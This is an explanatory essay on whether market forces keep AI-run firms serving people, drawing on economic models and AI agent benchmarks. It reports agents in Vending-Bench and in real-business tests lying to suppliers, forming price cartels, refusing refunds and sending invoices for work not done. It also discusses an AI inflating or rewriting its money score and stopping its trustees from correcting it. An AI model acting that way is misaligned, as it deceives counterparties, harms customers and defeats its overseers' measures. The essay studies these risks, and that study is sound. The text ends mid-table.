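The economist Robert Murphy replied to Alexander in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), published by the free-market foundation FEE. Murphy argues that the price of an input comes from what final customers will pay. Land in a wine region is expensive because it can grow grapes, and grapes are expensive because drinkers value the wine. Any company, whether a person or an algorithm runs it, has to make a profit, so it depends on its customers' judgments.

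Murphy adds that Alexander's two firms would never earn a return, because a unit of steel and a robot would always have to be worth the same. This is true of a loop that only replaces itself, but not of one that turns every 10 tonnes of steel into 12. Murphy calls the point about returns a quibble and puts more weight on property. Iron ore has owners, and if they are human they can refuse to sell it, so robots could not multiply without human approval.

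In the comments on Murphy's blog post *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reader asked what would stop robots from legally buying the land and the mines if they were very good at providing whatever the human owners wanted. Murphy answered that an owner would first have to choose to free the machines, so the outcome would still reflect a human preference. The reader replied that a fast-growing population could buy up everything without breaking any law, while the original owners spent their capital and ended up living on charity.

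The commenter seems to be right. Suppose the owner of a mine sells it to a machine-run company in exchange for bread for life. The owner's wants help to set the price of the mine at the sale, but afterwards the company decides how to use the ore, and a change in human tastes may have no effect on that decision. Property rights therefore protect people's influence only while they keep the property. Murphy is right that the price of ore depends on a final customer, but that customer is whoever has the money.

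Line 2 should therefore make the weaker claim that money has value because some seller will accept it. If a machine-run power company accepts dollars, the trustees' AI has a use for dollars even if no person does.

### Machines that make machines

Murphy's reply suggests that people would be safe if they never sold their property. But *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the firms and electricity, yet machines end up producing nothing for them.

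The model has three goods: machines, electricity and a consumer good, such as bread. The supply of electricity is fixed. Each firm runs one machine, which lasts for one round, and decides how much electricity to give it. Firms maximise profit and take prices as given, and new firms enter until profits are zero. But a firm can't decide how its machine divides its output between new machines and bread. Each machine's software contains a number h. The machine first makes h new machines, each with a copy of the same software, and then uses any remaining capacity to make bread.

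A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose that a machine with e units of electricity produces

f(e) = 4e / (1 + e)

units of output, which can be machines or bread, and that 100 units of electricity are available each round.

| Machines in use | Electricity for each | Total output | Output needed to replace the machines | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
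| 300 | 0.33 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines whose h is 1, so that each machine makes one replacement and one loaf. If a loaf costs 1, a machine and a unit of electricity each cost 1 too. For each machine, a firm spends 2 on the machine and its electricity and earns 2 from selling the replacement and the loaf.

Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with an h of 1.1. Each makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 loaves. Whether they spread depends on what buyers can see.

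If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines with different values of h can have different prices. Ely and Szentes show that there is a market equilibrium in which any machine with an h above 1 is worth nothing. A firm that owns a faulty machine would earn 0.9 from bread and nothing from new machines by running it, but would pay 1 for electricity. It would lose 0.1, so it leaves the machine unplugged and the fault dies out.

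If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity. A faulty machine earns 1.1 from new machines and 0.9 from bread, for the same total of 2 as any other machine, so its owner has no reason to unplug it. The number of faulty machines grows by 10% a round, while the others only replace themselves. A fault that starts in one machine in a million will have spread to one in a thousand after 73 rounds.

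Ely and Szentes call an equilibrium stable if a small batch of altered machines can't spread through it. The economy with 100 machines fails this condition. In the only other equilibrium, shown in the last row of the table, machines make only machines. This equilibrium is stable because each machine has just enough electricity to make one replacement, so no change in software could make it multiply faster.

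### Imperfect inspection

Real buyers would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. In the third version of the model, anyone buying a machine sees a reading of how many machines its maker produced, with an error of at most a in either direction. A maker with an h of 1 can't give a reading above 1 + a, so a higher one reveals a fault. Suppose buyers scrap every machine that comes with such a reading. Each faulty machine then leaves, on average,

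h × G(1 + a − h)

machines in use, where G(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The first term is the number of machines it makes and the second is its chance of escaping detection.

Ely and Szentes prove that this product is greater than 1 for some h slightly above 1, however small a is. A tiny fault gives a machine a tiny advantage, but the chance that buyers will detect it is much smaller. Suppose a is 0.1 and the density of errors falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at that limit. Buyers will catch a machine with an h of 1.05 in 12.5% of cases, so it leaves 0.92 machines on average and the fault dies out. They will catch one with an h of 1.01 in only 0.5% of cases, so it leaves 1.005 machines and the fault spreads. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless transparency is perfect, the only stable equilibrium has zero human consumption.

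This conclusion depends on the proof's assumption that the density of errors falls continuously to zero at the limit. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with an h of 1.01 in 5% of cases, and it would leave only 0.96 machines on average. Scrapping suspicious machines would then contain faults of every size. The assumption is reasonable because very large errors are often rare in practice.

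The proof also doesn't establish how fast a fault would spread. In the example with rarer large errors, the fastest-spreading fault takes about 140 rounds to double if buyers scrap every suspicious machine. If the readings were ten times as precise, it would take about 14,000 rounds. People might have plenty of time to find another remedy, unless machines reproduced very quickly.

### Why ownership doesn't help

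At the start, the owner of a faulty machine earns as much as everyone else, so nobody has a private reason to remove the fault, even though bread becomes scarcer for everyone as the fault spreads. In the final state, people still own the whole economy but get no income from it, because machines and electricity both have a price of zero.

A hungry owner can't solve the problem alone. She could give her machine unlimited free electricity, but its h would be so high that it would never make bread. All the owners together could unplug every machine, but that wouldn't feed them either, because people in this model can't rewrite the software or bake by hand. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. In a version where firms choose how to divide output themselves, Ely and Szentes find that the market produces as much bread as possible.

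The model has no controller to fix prices, budgets or wants, and every market clears. Yet in the final state people have no income and no machine makes bread, so if everyone came to want bread twice as much, neither prices nor output would change. People can therefore lose their influence over production without anybody taking it from them.

The economist Tyler Cowen suggested three changes to the model in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. One was to drop the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling all the inputs doubles the output. If costs rose with scale instead, machines that only copied themselves would find it harder to keep multiplying. But other machines would face the same rising costs, so it isn't clear that the faulty ones would lose their advantage.

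Cowen also suggests allowing a wider range of contracts between people and machines, since people in the model can do little except destroy the faulty machines they detect. If machines respond to rewards, a contract might get them to produce bread. This would help with an AI that had its own goals, but less with a copying error, because a contract can't reward a number in a machine's software. The last suggestion is to consider machines that multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people. Cowen didn't work out how any of these changes would affect the result.

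### Do companies need human customers?

Many people find it reassuring that companies need customers. They reason that machines have no wants of their own, so if people lost their wages, companies would have nobody to sell to. Governments would then, in their view, have to keep giving people money, perhaps through a basic income, or the economy would collapse.

Companies as a group lose by paying their own customers. Suppose the state taxes companies 100 and gives the money to the public, who spend it all on goods that cost 60 to make. The companies get their 100 back but use up 60 worth of materials, energy and machine time. Without the tax, they could have kept the 100 and used those resources for something their owners wanted, such as rockets, palaces or data centres. A single bakery might still gain if other firms paid most of the tax.

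The owners also might not run out of things to want. Two rivals who each want more computing power or more weapons than the other can keep spending indefinitely, even if there is a limit to how many palaces a person can enjoy. A government might still pay a basic income because voters demanded it or because it feared a revolt. People would then receive the income because of their votes or their power to disrupt, not because they were useful as shoppers.

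The argument is better when factories would otherwise stand idle, because giving people money to spend can put those factories back to work and leave almost everyone better off. In February 2026, people publicly disputed whether AI would create that situation.

### Ghost GDP

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which its publisher calls a scenario and not a prediction, is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI, the displaced workers spend less, and companies that sell to them respond to falling sales by buying more AI. One former product manager who earned $180,000 a year now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. The memo calls the result "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates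 through the real economy. It notes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

The economics blogger Noah Smith replied in Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that the scenario has no explicit model of the economy, so readers can't tell which assumptions cause the crash. Smith sees two vaguely plausible ways for an AI boom to cause one, but he considers both unlikely and thinks governments would know how to respond. Cowen answers no in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). His argument, which covers only people who still have money, is that falling prices might tempt them to hold on to it, but the new goods would be too attractive to resist.

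*2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the large trading firm Citadel Securities, gave the most detailed reply. In national accounts, total output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If AI raises measured output, at least one of these must rise too, so output can't boom while total demand collapses. Profits also get spent eventually, although their owners spend a smaller part of each extra dollar than workers do. Citadel Securities thinks a lasting slump would require very fast adoption, the replacement of almost all labour, no government response, few investment opportunities, and computing power that could expand without limit. It expects the last condition to fail, because heavy use of AI would raise the cost of computing until human workers were cheaper for some tasks.

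The firm also pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. That was reasonable evidence against an immediate collapse, but it is little help in predicting what will happen as AI improves.

### A slump or a change of customers

Two different dangers were confused in the dispute. In a slump, total spending falls below what the economy could produce, so goods go unsold and factories stand idle. In a lasting shift of demand, total spending holds up, but a larger share of it comes from other buyers.

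An example from Citrini Research can illustrate both. A company spends $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI. Later it spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. If its sales haven't changed, its profit rises by $15 million. If the owners leave this money idle, other businesses lose customers and there may be a slump. If they spend or invest it, total spending is the same as before. But staff now receive 67% of the $105 million, down from 95%, so their wants have less influence on what the economy produces.

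The accounting argument counts against a slump in total spending, but it doesn't rule out a shift in spending from people to companies. Somebody has to buy the output, but the buyer could be a company building a data centre. Citadel Securities itself put investment in AI at $650 billion, or about 2% of GDP, and companies spent this mostly on what machines need, such as chips and buildings. In Citrini's scenario, too, chipmakers go on reporting record revenues while shops lose their customers. Businesses can also spend a great deal on running the machines.

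Such a shift can also last a long time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause" in Britain in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when output per person rose but wages stagnated. The economist Robert Allen, who named it after Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, thinks that the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s, although neither period was one long slump.

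The trustees' AI would have a reason to prevent a slump, perhaps even by giving people money, because a slump would shrink its income. It would have no such reason to prevent a shift, because its balance could grow just as quickly from selling power and chips to other companies.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible stages of such a shift. In relative disempowerment, people keep a good deal of wealth and may even grow richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. Growth figures look healthy, while more and more activity goes into computing infrastructure and other things that AI systems use. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich.

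Whether the first stage leads to the second depends on what happens to the prices of necessities. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 1,800 while people's income doubles from 90 to 180, so that their share drops from 90% to 10%. They can still buy a third more food than before if its price has risen by half, but a third less if its price has tripled. Farms need land and energy that AI companies may want too, so people's incomes would have to keep pace with what those companies will pay.

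Kulveit and colleagues expect some other things to become very cheap, including entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters. A household might therefore have unlimited entertainment but not enough food, and an average of all prices could hide the problem. They also worry that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on. A fertiliser plant, for example, has large fixed costs. If its customers' spending fell below those costs, it might close rather than produce a little less, and the remaining customers couldn't buy fertiliser even at the old price.

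People also use their economic power deliberately, through boycotts, strikes and donations, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken these methods too. A company that people refuse to work for could staff itself with AI. A boycott would be much less of a threat to a company if the people boycotting it accounted for 10% of its sales rather than 90%.

All this assumes that people lose most of their income from work and don't make up for it by owning capital or receiving public money. Kulveit and colleagues consider both possibilities, along with a basic income, but think that people's influence on economic decisions would still decline. If people owned nearly all the capital and kept spending the returns on themselves, however, their wants could still determine most of what is produced, provided that the machines did what their owners paid for. The model with faulty machines shows how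 owning the capital could fail to give people that influence.

### When software does the shopping

People can also lose influence while they still have money, if software spends it badly for them. Besides the danger that proxy buyers' mistakes will make prices stop reflecting what people want, Hadfield and Koh describe a simpler harm, in which a proxy buys the wrong things at given prices, as a careless shopper would. This can happen even when the mistakes cancel out and leave prices unchanged, because some people will still get bread they don't want while others who want it go without.

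If everyone uses the same shopping assistant, the mistakes are unlikely to cancel out. One flaw in it could affect every purchase at once, and its users may together buy enough to move the price, so having millions of shoppers protects the market less than it appears to.

Proxies may also strengthen the link between people and prices. Hadfield and Koh expect them to bring markets closer to the textbook ideal because they can search more widely than a person would. In Citrini's scenario, shopping agents compare every delivery service before each order, and companies that relied on customers' habits lose their profits. Demand becomes more elastic, so under the earlier pricing rule sellers have to charge less.

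Even a systematic mistake can help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite research by Dai and Koh in which distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. For example, the baker with a monopoly and no costs did best by charging 5 or 6 a loaf. If every proxy undervalues a loaf by 2, the best price drops to 4 or 5. At the lower price in each case, the buyers' total gain, measured by their true values, rises from 15 to 20. The person who values a loaf at 5 no longer gets one but loses nothing, because they had been paying 5 for it. The baker's takings fall from 30 to 20.

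A baker in that position would have a reason to change the proxies. Raising each proxy's valuation back to its owner's true one would bring in 10 more a day, and raising it further would bring in even more. If the trustees' AI ran the assistant as well as the bakery, it could raise the valuations without persuading any customer to like bread more.

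## What a money score measures

The trustees told their AI to make the fund's balance as large as possible, probably because they assumed a larger balance would let the fund buy more. It usually does, but a bank balance, a market valuation and purchasing power are different quantities, and an AI can sometimes raise one without changing the others.

A recorded balance is a number in a ledger, so it needs only a computer to store it and a rule about who may change it. A market valuation is an asset's latest price multiplied by its quantity, so a high valuation needs a few trades at a high price. Purchasing power needs someone who will exchange real goods for money, though a machine could do this, as in the loop of steel and robots.

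### Why sellers accept money

A baker accepts a banknote because she expects the miller to accept it from her. Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright modelled this reasoning in *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (1993). In their model, people make different goods and meet at random. To simplify, suppose a fraction x of the people the baker meets make something she wants, and the same fraction want bread. Barter works only if she meets someone who does both, which happens in x² of her meetings. With a token, she needs someone who makes what she wants and accepts tokens. If a fraction a of people accept them, this happens in x × a of her meetings.

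She should therefore accept a token if a is greater than x. If x is one tenth, barter succeeds in one meeting in a hundred, while a token succeeds in one in ten if everybody accepts it and never if nobody does. People accept tokens if they expect others to, and refuse them if they expect others to refuse, so either belief can sustain itself. This reasoning does not depend on the traders being human.

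Governments can give people a firmer reason to accept money by demanding taxes in it. Suppose the AI in the controlled town made each of the 10,000 residents hand in 10 tokens a week or lose their home, and paid 10 tokens for a day's work. It would get 10,000 days of work a week even if its shops were empty. If it cut the pay to 5 tokens, it would get 20,000 days. Residents would want the tokens only because of the threat, and the AI would decide how much work each token bought.

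### A company that pays its own customers

Suppose an agent pays 1,000 people 100 a day each and sells each of them a day's meals for 100. It pays out as much as it takes in, so its balance is the same every evening, even though its turnover of 100,000 a day looks like that of a healthy business. In effect, it exchanges 1,000 people's meals each day for whatever work they do.

Higher prices would help only for a while. If the meals cost 110, the customers would have to find the extra 10 from their savings. Someone with savings of 500 could do so for fifty days. The agent would gain 500,000 in all, and then nobody could pay more than 100. In any group whose members trade only with each other,

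rise in the agent's balance = fall in everyone else's balances + new money.

The fund in the controlled town took in a million tokens a week from shoppers. It was an exception to this rule only because the AI also ran the mint that issued the tokens. If the fund had paid the residents' allowances out of its own balance, it would have gained nothing. And an AI with a mint could credit the million directly to the fund, without any residents, shops or bread. An AI scored on a balance it can write itself doesn't need people even to go through the motions of buying.

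But if the 1,000 people make something that outsiders buy for 30,000 a day, the agent's balance rises by the same amount. The agent then depends on them as workers, like the zinc producers in Thompson's model, though it still gains nothing from their appetite for meals.

The agent can also grow richer on paper by marking up what it owns. Suppose it issues a million new tokens and one sells for 10. At that price, all the tokens are "worth" 10 million. But the buyer could be another account that the agent controls, in which case the agent has only moved 10 between its own accounts. If it paid itself 20 for another token the next day, the valuation would double.

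To spend any of this, the agent has to find other buyers. Suppose outsiders would buy 100 tokens at 10 each, another 100 at 9, and so on down to 1. The agent could then sell 1,000 tokens for a total of 5,500. Its remaining 999,000 tokens would be valued at 999,000, based on the last sale price of 1, but nobody would buy them even at that price.

| What the agent does | Its recorded balance | Valuation of its tokens | What it can buy |
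|---|---|---|---|
| Sells meals to people it pays | No change | No change | No change |
| Credits itself with a million | Up by a million | No change | More only if sellers accept the new money |
| Sells itself one token for 10 | No change | Up to 10 million | No change |
| Then sells 1,000 tokens to outsiders | Up by 5,500 | Down to 999,000 | 5,500 worth of goods more |

The agent could turn more of the valuation into money by borrowing from a careless lender. If a bank lent it a million against tokens valued at 10 million, the agent could spend the million and leave the bank with the tokens.

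### Trading with yourself

In a wash trade, the same party is in effect both buyer and seller. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) examined 29 cryptocurrency exchanges and estimated that wash trades made up, on average, more than 70% of reported volume on the unregulated ones. The fake volume moved exchanges up the rankings and temporarily distorted prices.

Researchers usually can't see who is behind an account, so they look at trade sizes. People tend to trade in round amounts, while programs that generate fake trades often don't. Suppose regulated exchanges have four unrounded trades for every round one, and another exchange reports 100 round trades and 1,600 unrounded ones. If the round trades are genuine, about 400 of the unrounded ones should be too. That leaves 1,200 suspicious trades, or 71% of the total.

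Another method uses Benford's law, the pattern that in many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. For each digit in turn, the researchers assumed that every trade beginning with it was genuine, and worked out the whole distribution of trade sizes that this implied. On regulated exchanges the results differed from the actual distribution by only 3.1%, which they took to mean that there was no wash trading. For the other exchanges, this method gives much lower estimates of wash trading than counting round numbers does. *Crypto Wash Trading* treats these estimates as lower bounds because genuine trades should fit the pattern, however varied the traders are, but fake trades can fit it too.

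Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have had the same problem. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied Polymarket, where every trade leaves a public record of the accounts involved. They looked for groups of accounts that opened and closed positions mainly by trading with one another. They estimated that wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's total volume, and that its share reached nearly 60% in December 2024. They inferred this from trading patterns, since the records don't name the accounts' owners.

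Some firms have sold wash trading as a service. In 2024 the FBI created a cryptocurrency, NexFundAI, as bait, and the trading firm CLS Global agreed to fake trades in it to attract investors. CLS Global pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025 and agreed to pay more than $400,000.

Clients pay for fake trades in the hope that real buyers will follow. A wash trade moves money in a circle and loses some of it if the exchange charges a fee. At 0.1% for each side, a million dollars of fake volume costs $2,000. Unless outsiders eventually pay, the scheme makes a loss. The need for outside money limits an AI that maximises purchasing power, although the outsiders it needs are about to lose money. An AI scored on the valuation itself has no such limit, because its score rises whether or not real buyers follow.

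### Customers made from three numbers

Current AI agents usually can't edit their own balance, so they have to earn money to raise it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the predecessor of Vending-Bench 2, scored agents on net worth, which was their cash plus their unsold stock at purchase price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218, against $844 for the one human who tried. But on cash alone, the human did about as well as Claude, and only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than the $500 it started with. In the run with the highest net worth, the model kept ordering new products while older ones sat in storage.

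A drink that an agent had bought for $5 therefore counted as $5 even if no customer would have paid that much. Vending-Bench 2 fixes this, since its instructions state that "unrealized potential profits do not count". The bank balance still leaves out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for a simulated year at $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

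In the original version, a language model supplied three numbers for each product: a reference price, a base level of sales, and an elasticity. The simulation cuts sales when the price is above the reference price, then adjusts them for the day, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds random noise. Suppose a can has a reference price of $2 and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.50, which is 25% higher, sales fall by 37.5%. If the can costs the agent $1, its most profitable price is about $2.17. If the reference price were $4, the most profitable price would be about $3.83. So the agent has to respond to demand, but that demand comes from assigned numbers, as it did for the programs that bid at random, rather than from people buying drinks.

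Andon Labs has also run an "Arena", in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. The balances below are averages for agents running a machine alone, but the conduct described comes from both kinds of test.

| Model | Balance after a year | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
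| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

The lies were often ordinary bargaining tricks. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for and not received. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price.

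Claude Opus 5's rivals also broke agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* lists 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

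Customers in these simulations can email to ask for refunds. Opus 5 paid out $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, and in one of them it reasoned that it could ignore the emails because there was no clear penalty. It may well have been right, because the factors that Andon Labs lists as affecting sales don't include how the agent has treated customers, whereas a real customer who doesn't get her money back can stop coming.

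Agents didn't need to cheat to score well. Astra earned the most without lying, and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still beat Opus 5. But honesty didn't reliably raise earnings either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that the model behaved better than its predecessors but was worse at making money. Fable 5, the next model Andon Labs tested, returned to some of the old tactics. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Agents with much the same instruction behaved very differently, so their training must have mattered as well as the score.

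### Customers who argue back

The shop in Project Vend lost money. Its customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who could message the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, and ask for things. They soon found that it would give discounts to almost anyone who asked. One employee pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for its 25% employee discount. Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

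Claudius stocked products that people asked for, such as the cubes, which an employee had jokingly requested, but it was poor at adjusting prices to what people would pay. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. Most of its price changes were reductions that customers had talked it into.

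In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran the business with better research tools and a rule that they check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the executive tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful caused many of the problems. Futurism reports that a similar shop run for journalists at the Wall Street Journal's offices started with $1,000 and went broke on purchases that included a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

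Real customers got refunds easily, while simulated ones often got none. The simulation may not be the only reason, because the models and their instructions also differed. But the office customers could argue, complain in front of colleagues and invent new tricks, none of which a sales formula can do.

Later tests sent agents out to find strangers who would pay. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Total revenue was zero. An agent can write an invoice by itself, but it needs somebody else to pay it. (Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so nobody knows whether a few recipients might have.)

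For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each ran five real businesses that started with $1,000 apiece, and all fifteen lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, including funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although it sold nothing and turned paying customers away because it read a delivery rule too literally. Three days is too short to tell whether the advertising would have paid off.

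Most tests of AI sellers have a similar weakness. *AutoVend* (2026) lists benchmarks for online shops, a supermarket and vending machines, and notes that they mainly score the accumulated economic outcome, which reveals little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

### Changing the number itself

A sufficiently capable agent might tamper with its score instead of selling anything. In the Slate Star Codex post about automated companies, Alexander predicts that some would hack into the stock market and "wirehead" themselves, AI researchers' term for a system taking control of its own measure of success. He also wonders whether such companies might take over the market together, "formally setting the share price of every company to infinity", and then never do anything again. He lists this half-jokingly among hopeful outcomes, but whoever controls the exchange's records can enter any price without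 a trade.

Purchasing power is harder to fake because it consists of real goods, but a score still has to measure it. One way is to divide the fund's balance by the price of a loaf of bread. If the fund held a million tokens and a loaf was priced at 2 tokens, the score would be 500,000 loaves. If the town's AI changed the price label to 0.02, the score would rise to 50 million, although the bakery baked no more bread. Stalin's government strengthened the ruble on paper in much the same way. The trustees could count only loaves that were delivered, which would at least force the AI to keep a bakery running, but loaves delivered to a warehouse would count as much as loaves delivered to a family.

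Some AIs trained to make money might come to want profitable trade rather than the number that records it, and these would not tamper with their scores. An AI that wanted the number itself would have no use for customers once it had tampered with its score, but it would still need the computers that stored the score and have a reason to stop the trustees from correcting it.

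## Markets that clear while people starve

An AI that could neither edit its score nor fix a price would have to earn its money from buyers who were free to refuse. If those buyers were people, their wants would set prices, and the self-limitation argument would look much stronger. But a want affects a price only when the person has money to spend on it, and economists often call such wants "effective demand" to distinguish them from need. People can lose food to richer buyers, as Frida lost the horse to Jane, even in a market where nobody has a monopoly and every loaf is sold.

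### The survival assumption

A competitive, or Walrasian, equilibrium is a set of prices at which every market clears when all buyers and sellers take prices as given. The standard proofs that one exists assume that each person could survive without trading, on what they own and can produce. Anyone who can do that can refuse a bad trade, so the assumption rules out starvation in equilibrium. *General Equilibrium Theory for Climate Change* (2023) describes the assumption as still common in the field.

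Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, object to the assumption that everyone could survive without trading, because few people could live for long on their own, even in peasant societies. They drop the assumption and ask whether the theory of market equilibrium still works. The answer matters for policy because freer markets are the remedy if people starve only when monopolies or bad laws distort markets, but a different remedy is needed if people also starve in perfect markets.

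### A farming economy with enough food

In Coles and Hammond's farming model, people differ only in how much land they own. Suppose each unit of crop takes one unit of land and one of labour. Each person can supply two units of labour and needs one unit of crop to live. Land averages 1.5 units per person, but half the people own none, so the other half own an average of 3 units.

If everyone worked, there would be 2 units of labour per head but only 1.5 of land. Land would therefore limit output to 1.5 units per head, 50% more than people need.

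Competition between farms removes any profit, so the price of a unit of crop equals the wage for one unit of labour plus the rent for one unit of land. Measured in crop, the wage and rent therefore add up to 1. While everyone is alive, there are more workers than the land needs, so they compete for jobs by accepting lower wages. But a landless worker who sells two units of labour needs a wage of at least 0.5 to buy the one unit of crop needed to survive. If the wage is lower, all the landless die. The remaining landowners can supply at most 1 unit of labour per head of the original population, which is too little to farm all the land, so landowners bid the wage up again. The wage and the rent both settle at 0.5.

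Farming all the land takes 1.5 units of labour per head, and each worker supplies 2, so there is work for three quarters of the population. All the landowners survive, and so do half of the landless. A landless survivor earns 2 × 0.5 = 1 and eats exactly that. An average landowner earns 1 from work and 1.5 from rent, and eats 2.5. Per head of the original population, the survivors eat 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.5, which is the whole crop. A quarter of the people die although there was enough food for everyone.

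This outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. All the land is in use, so another worker would add nothing to the harvest, and somebody else would have to give up food to feed a starving labourer. Coles and Hammond quote the economist Joan Robinson, who wrote that the hidden hand always does its work but "may work by strangulation". The landless can't help themselves by trading with each other, because they can't grow food without land. Private charity might help, but each donor would prefer others to give.

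Human wants still direct this economy. If grapes took the same land and labour as grain, and the average landowner decided to swap one unit of grain for grapes, a third of the land would change use. But if the starving quarter came to want grain twice as much, neither prices nor output would change.

### What Coles and Hammond prove

The example is what Coles and Hammond call a compensated equilibrium, which is weaker than a competitive equilibrium. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone gets the best they can afford at the going prices. Here, the labourers who die would work for 0.5, as their surviving neighbours do, but there are no jobs left. This happens because half the population is on the edge of survival at the same wage.

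The difficulty goes away if people's circumstances vary more. Suppose everyone owns some land and the average is still 1.5 units, but a quarter of the people own less than half a unit and some others own only a little more. The wage is now one third and the rent two thirds. Someone with exactly half a unit of land gets two thirds from work and one third from rent, which is just enough to survive. Anyone with less would starve even with a job. A person with 0.3 units, for example, can only rent out the land for 0.2 units of crop and eat that before dying. Three quarters of the people survive, as before, but now everybody gets the best they can afford.

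Coles and Hammond prove that a competitive equilibrium exists under more general conditions of this kind. The population must be so large that one person makes no difference, and people's needs or possessions must vary enough that no sizeable group is on the edge of survival at once. Each part of the population must also have something to offer that the rest would value. These conditions don't guarantee that everyone survives, and in related work Hammond finds that universal survival requires a further assumption.

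Any such equilibrium is also Pareto efficient, and the usual proof still works. Suppose some other arrangement would make everyone better off. Nobody could have afforded their share of it at market prices, or they would have bought it. Together, the shares would therefore cost more than everything the economy has to sell, so the economy could not provide them.

The model describes a single moment, whereas hunger kills slowly and often through disease. Coles and Hammond believe a model that included time would lead to much the same conclusion, but they don't build one.

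### Land, money and cheaper food

Land reform would save everyone in the original example. With 1.5 units each, people could farm their own plots and eat 1.5.

A payment to everyone would work too. Suppose the state taxes rent at two thirds and gives each person enough to buy one unit of crop. With everyone alive there are too many workers, so the wage falls to zero and the rent rises to 1. An average landowner receives 3 in rent, pays 2 in tax and gets 1 back, and so keeps 2. The landless live on the payment. People in this model work for nothing because they place no value on leisure, but Coles and Hammond report essentially the same results when labour supply can vary. The state could instead buy the food and give each person one unit.

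Subsidising food saves nobody here. Suppose the state pays a fifth of the price of food and covers the cost by taxing rent at one third. Farms then receive 1.25 for food instead of 1, while shoppers still pay 1. Farms compete for land until the rent reaches 0.75. The landowner pays 0.25 of that in tax and keeps 0.5, as before. If the subsidy did make food cheaper for shoppers, all the landless could live on a wage of 0.5. There would again be too many workers, and the wage would fall until it bought no more than before. This result assumes that farms must use one unit of land for each unit of labour; if they could vary the mix, the taxes could change the result.

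Suppose, under the same formulas, that a labour-saving invention halves the labour needed for each unit of crop, and that every landowner has enough land to live on. The landowners can then farm all the land themselves, so the wage falls to zero and all the landless die.

| | Share who survive | Crop eaten by a landless survivor | Crop eaten by an average landowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 75% | 1 | 2.5 |
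| Equal plots of land | 100% | Nobody is landless | 1.5 |
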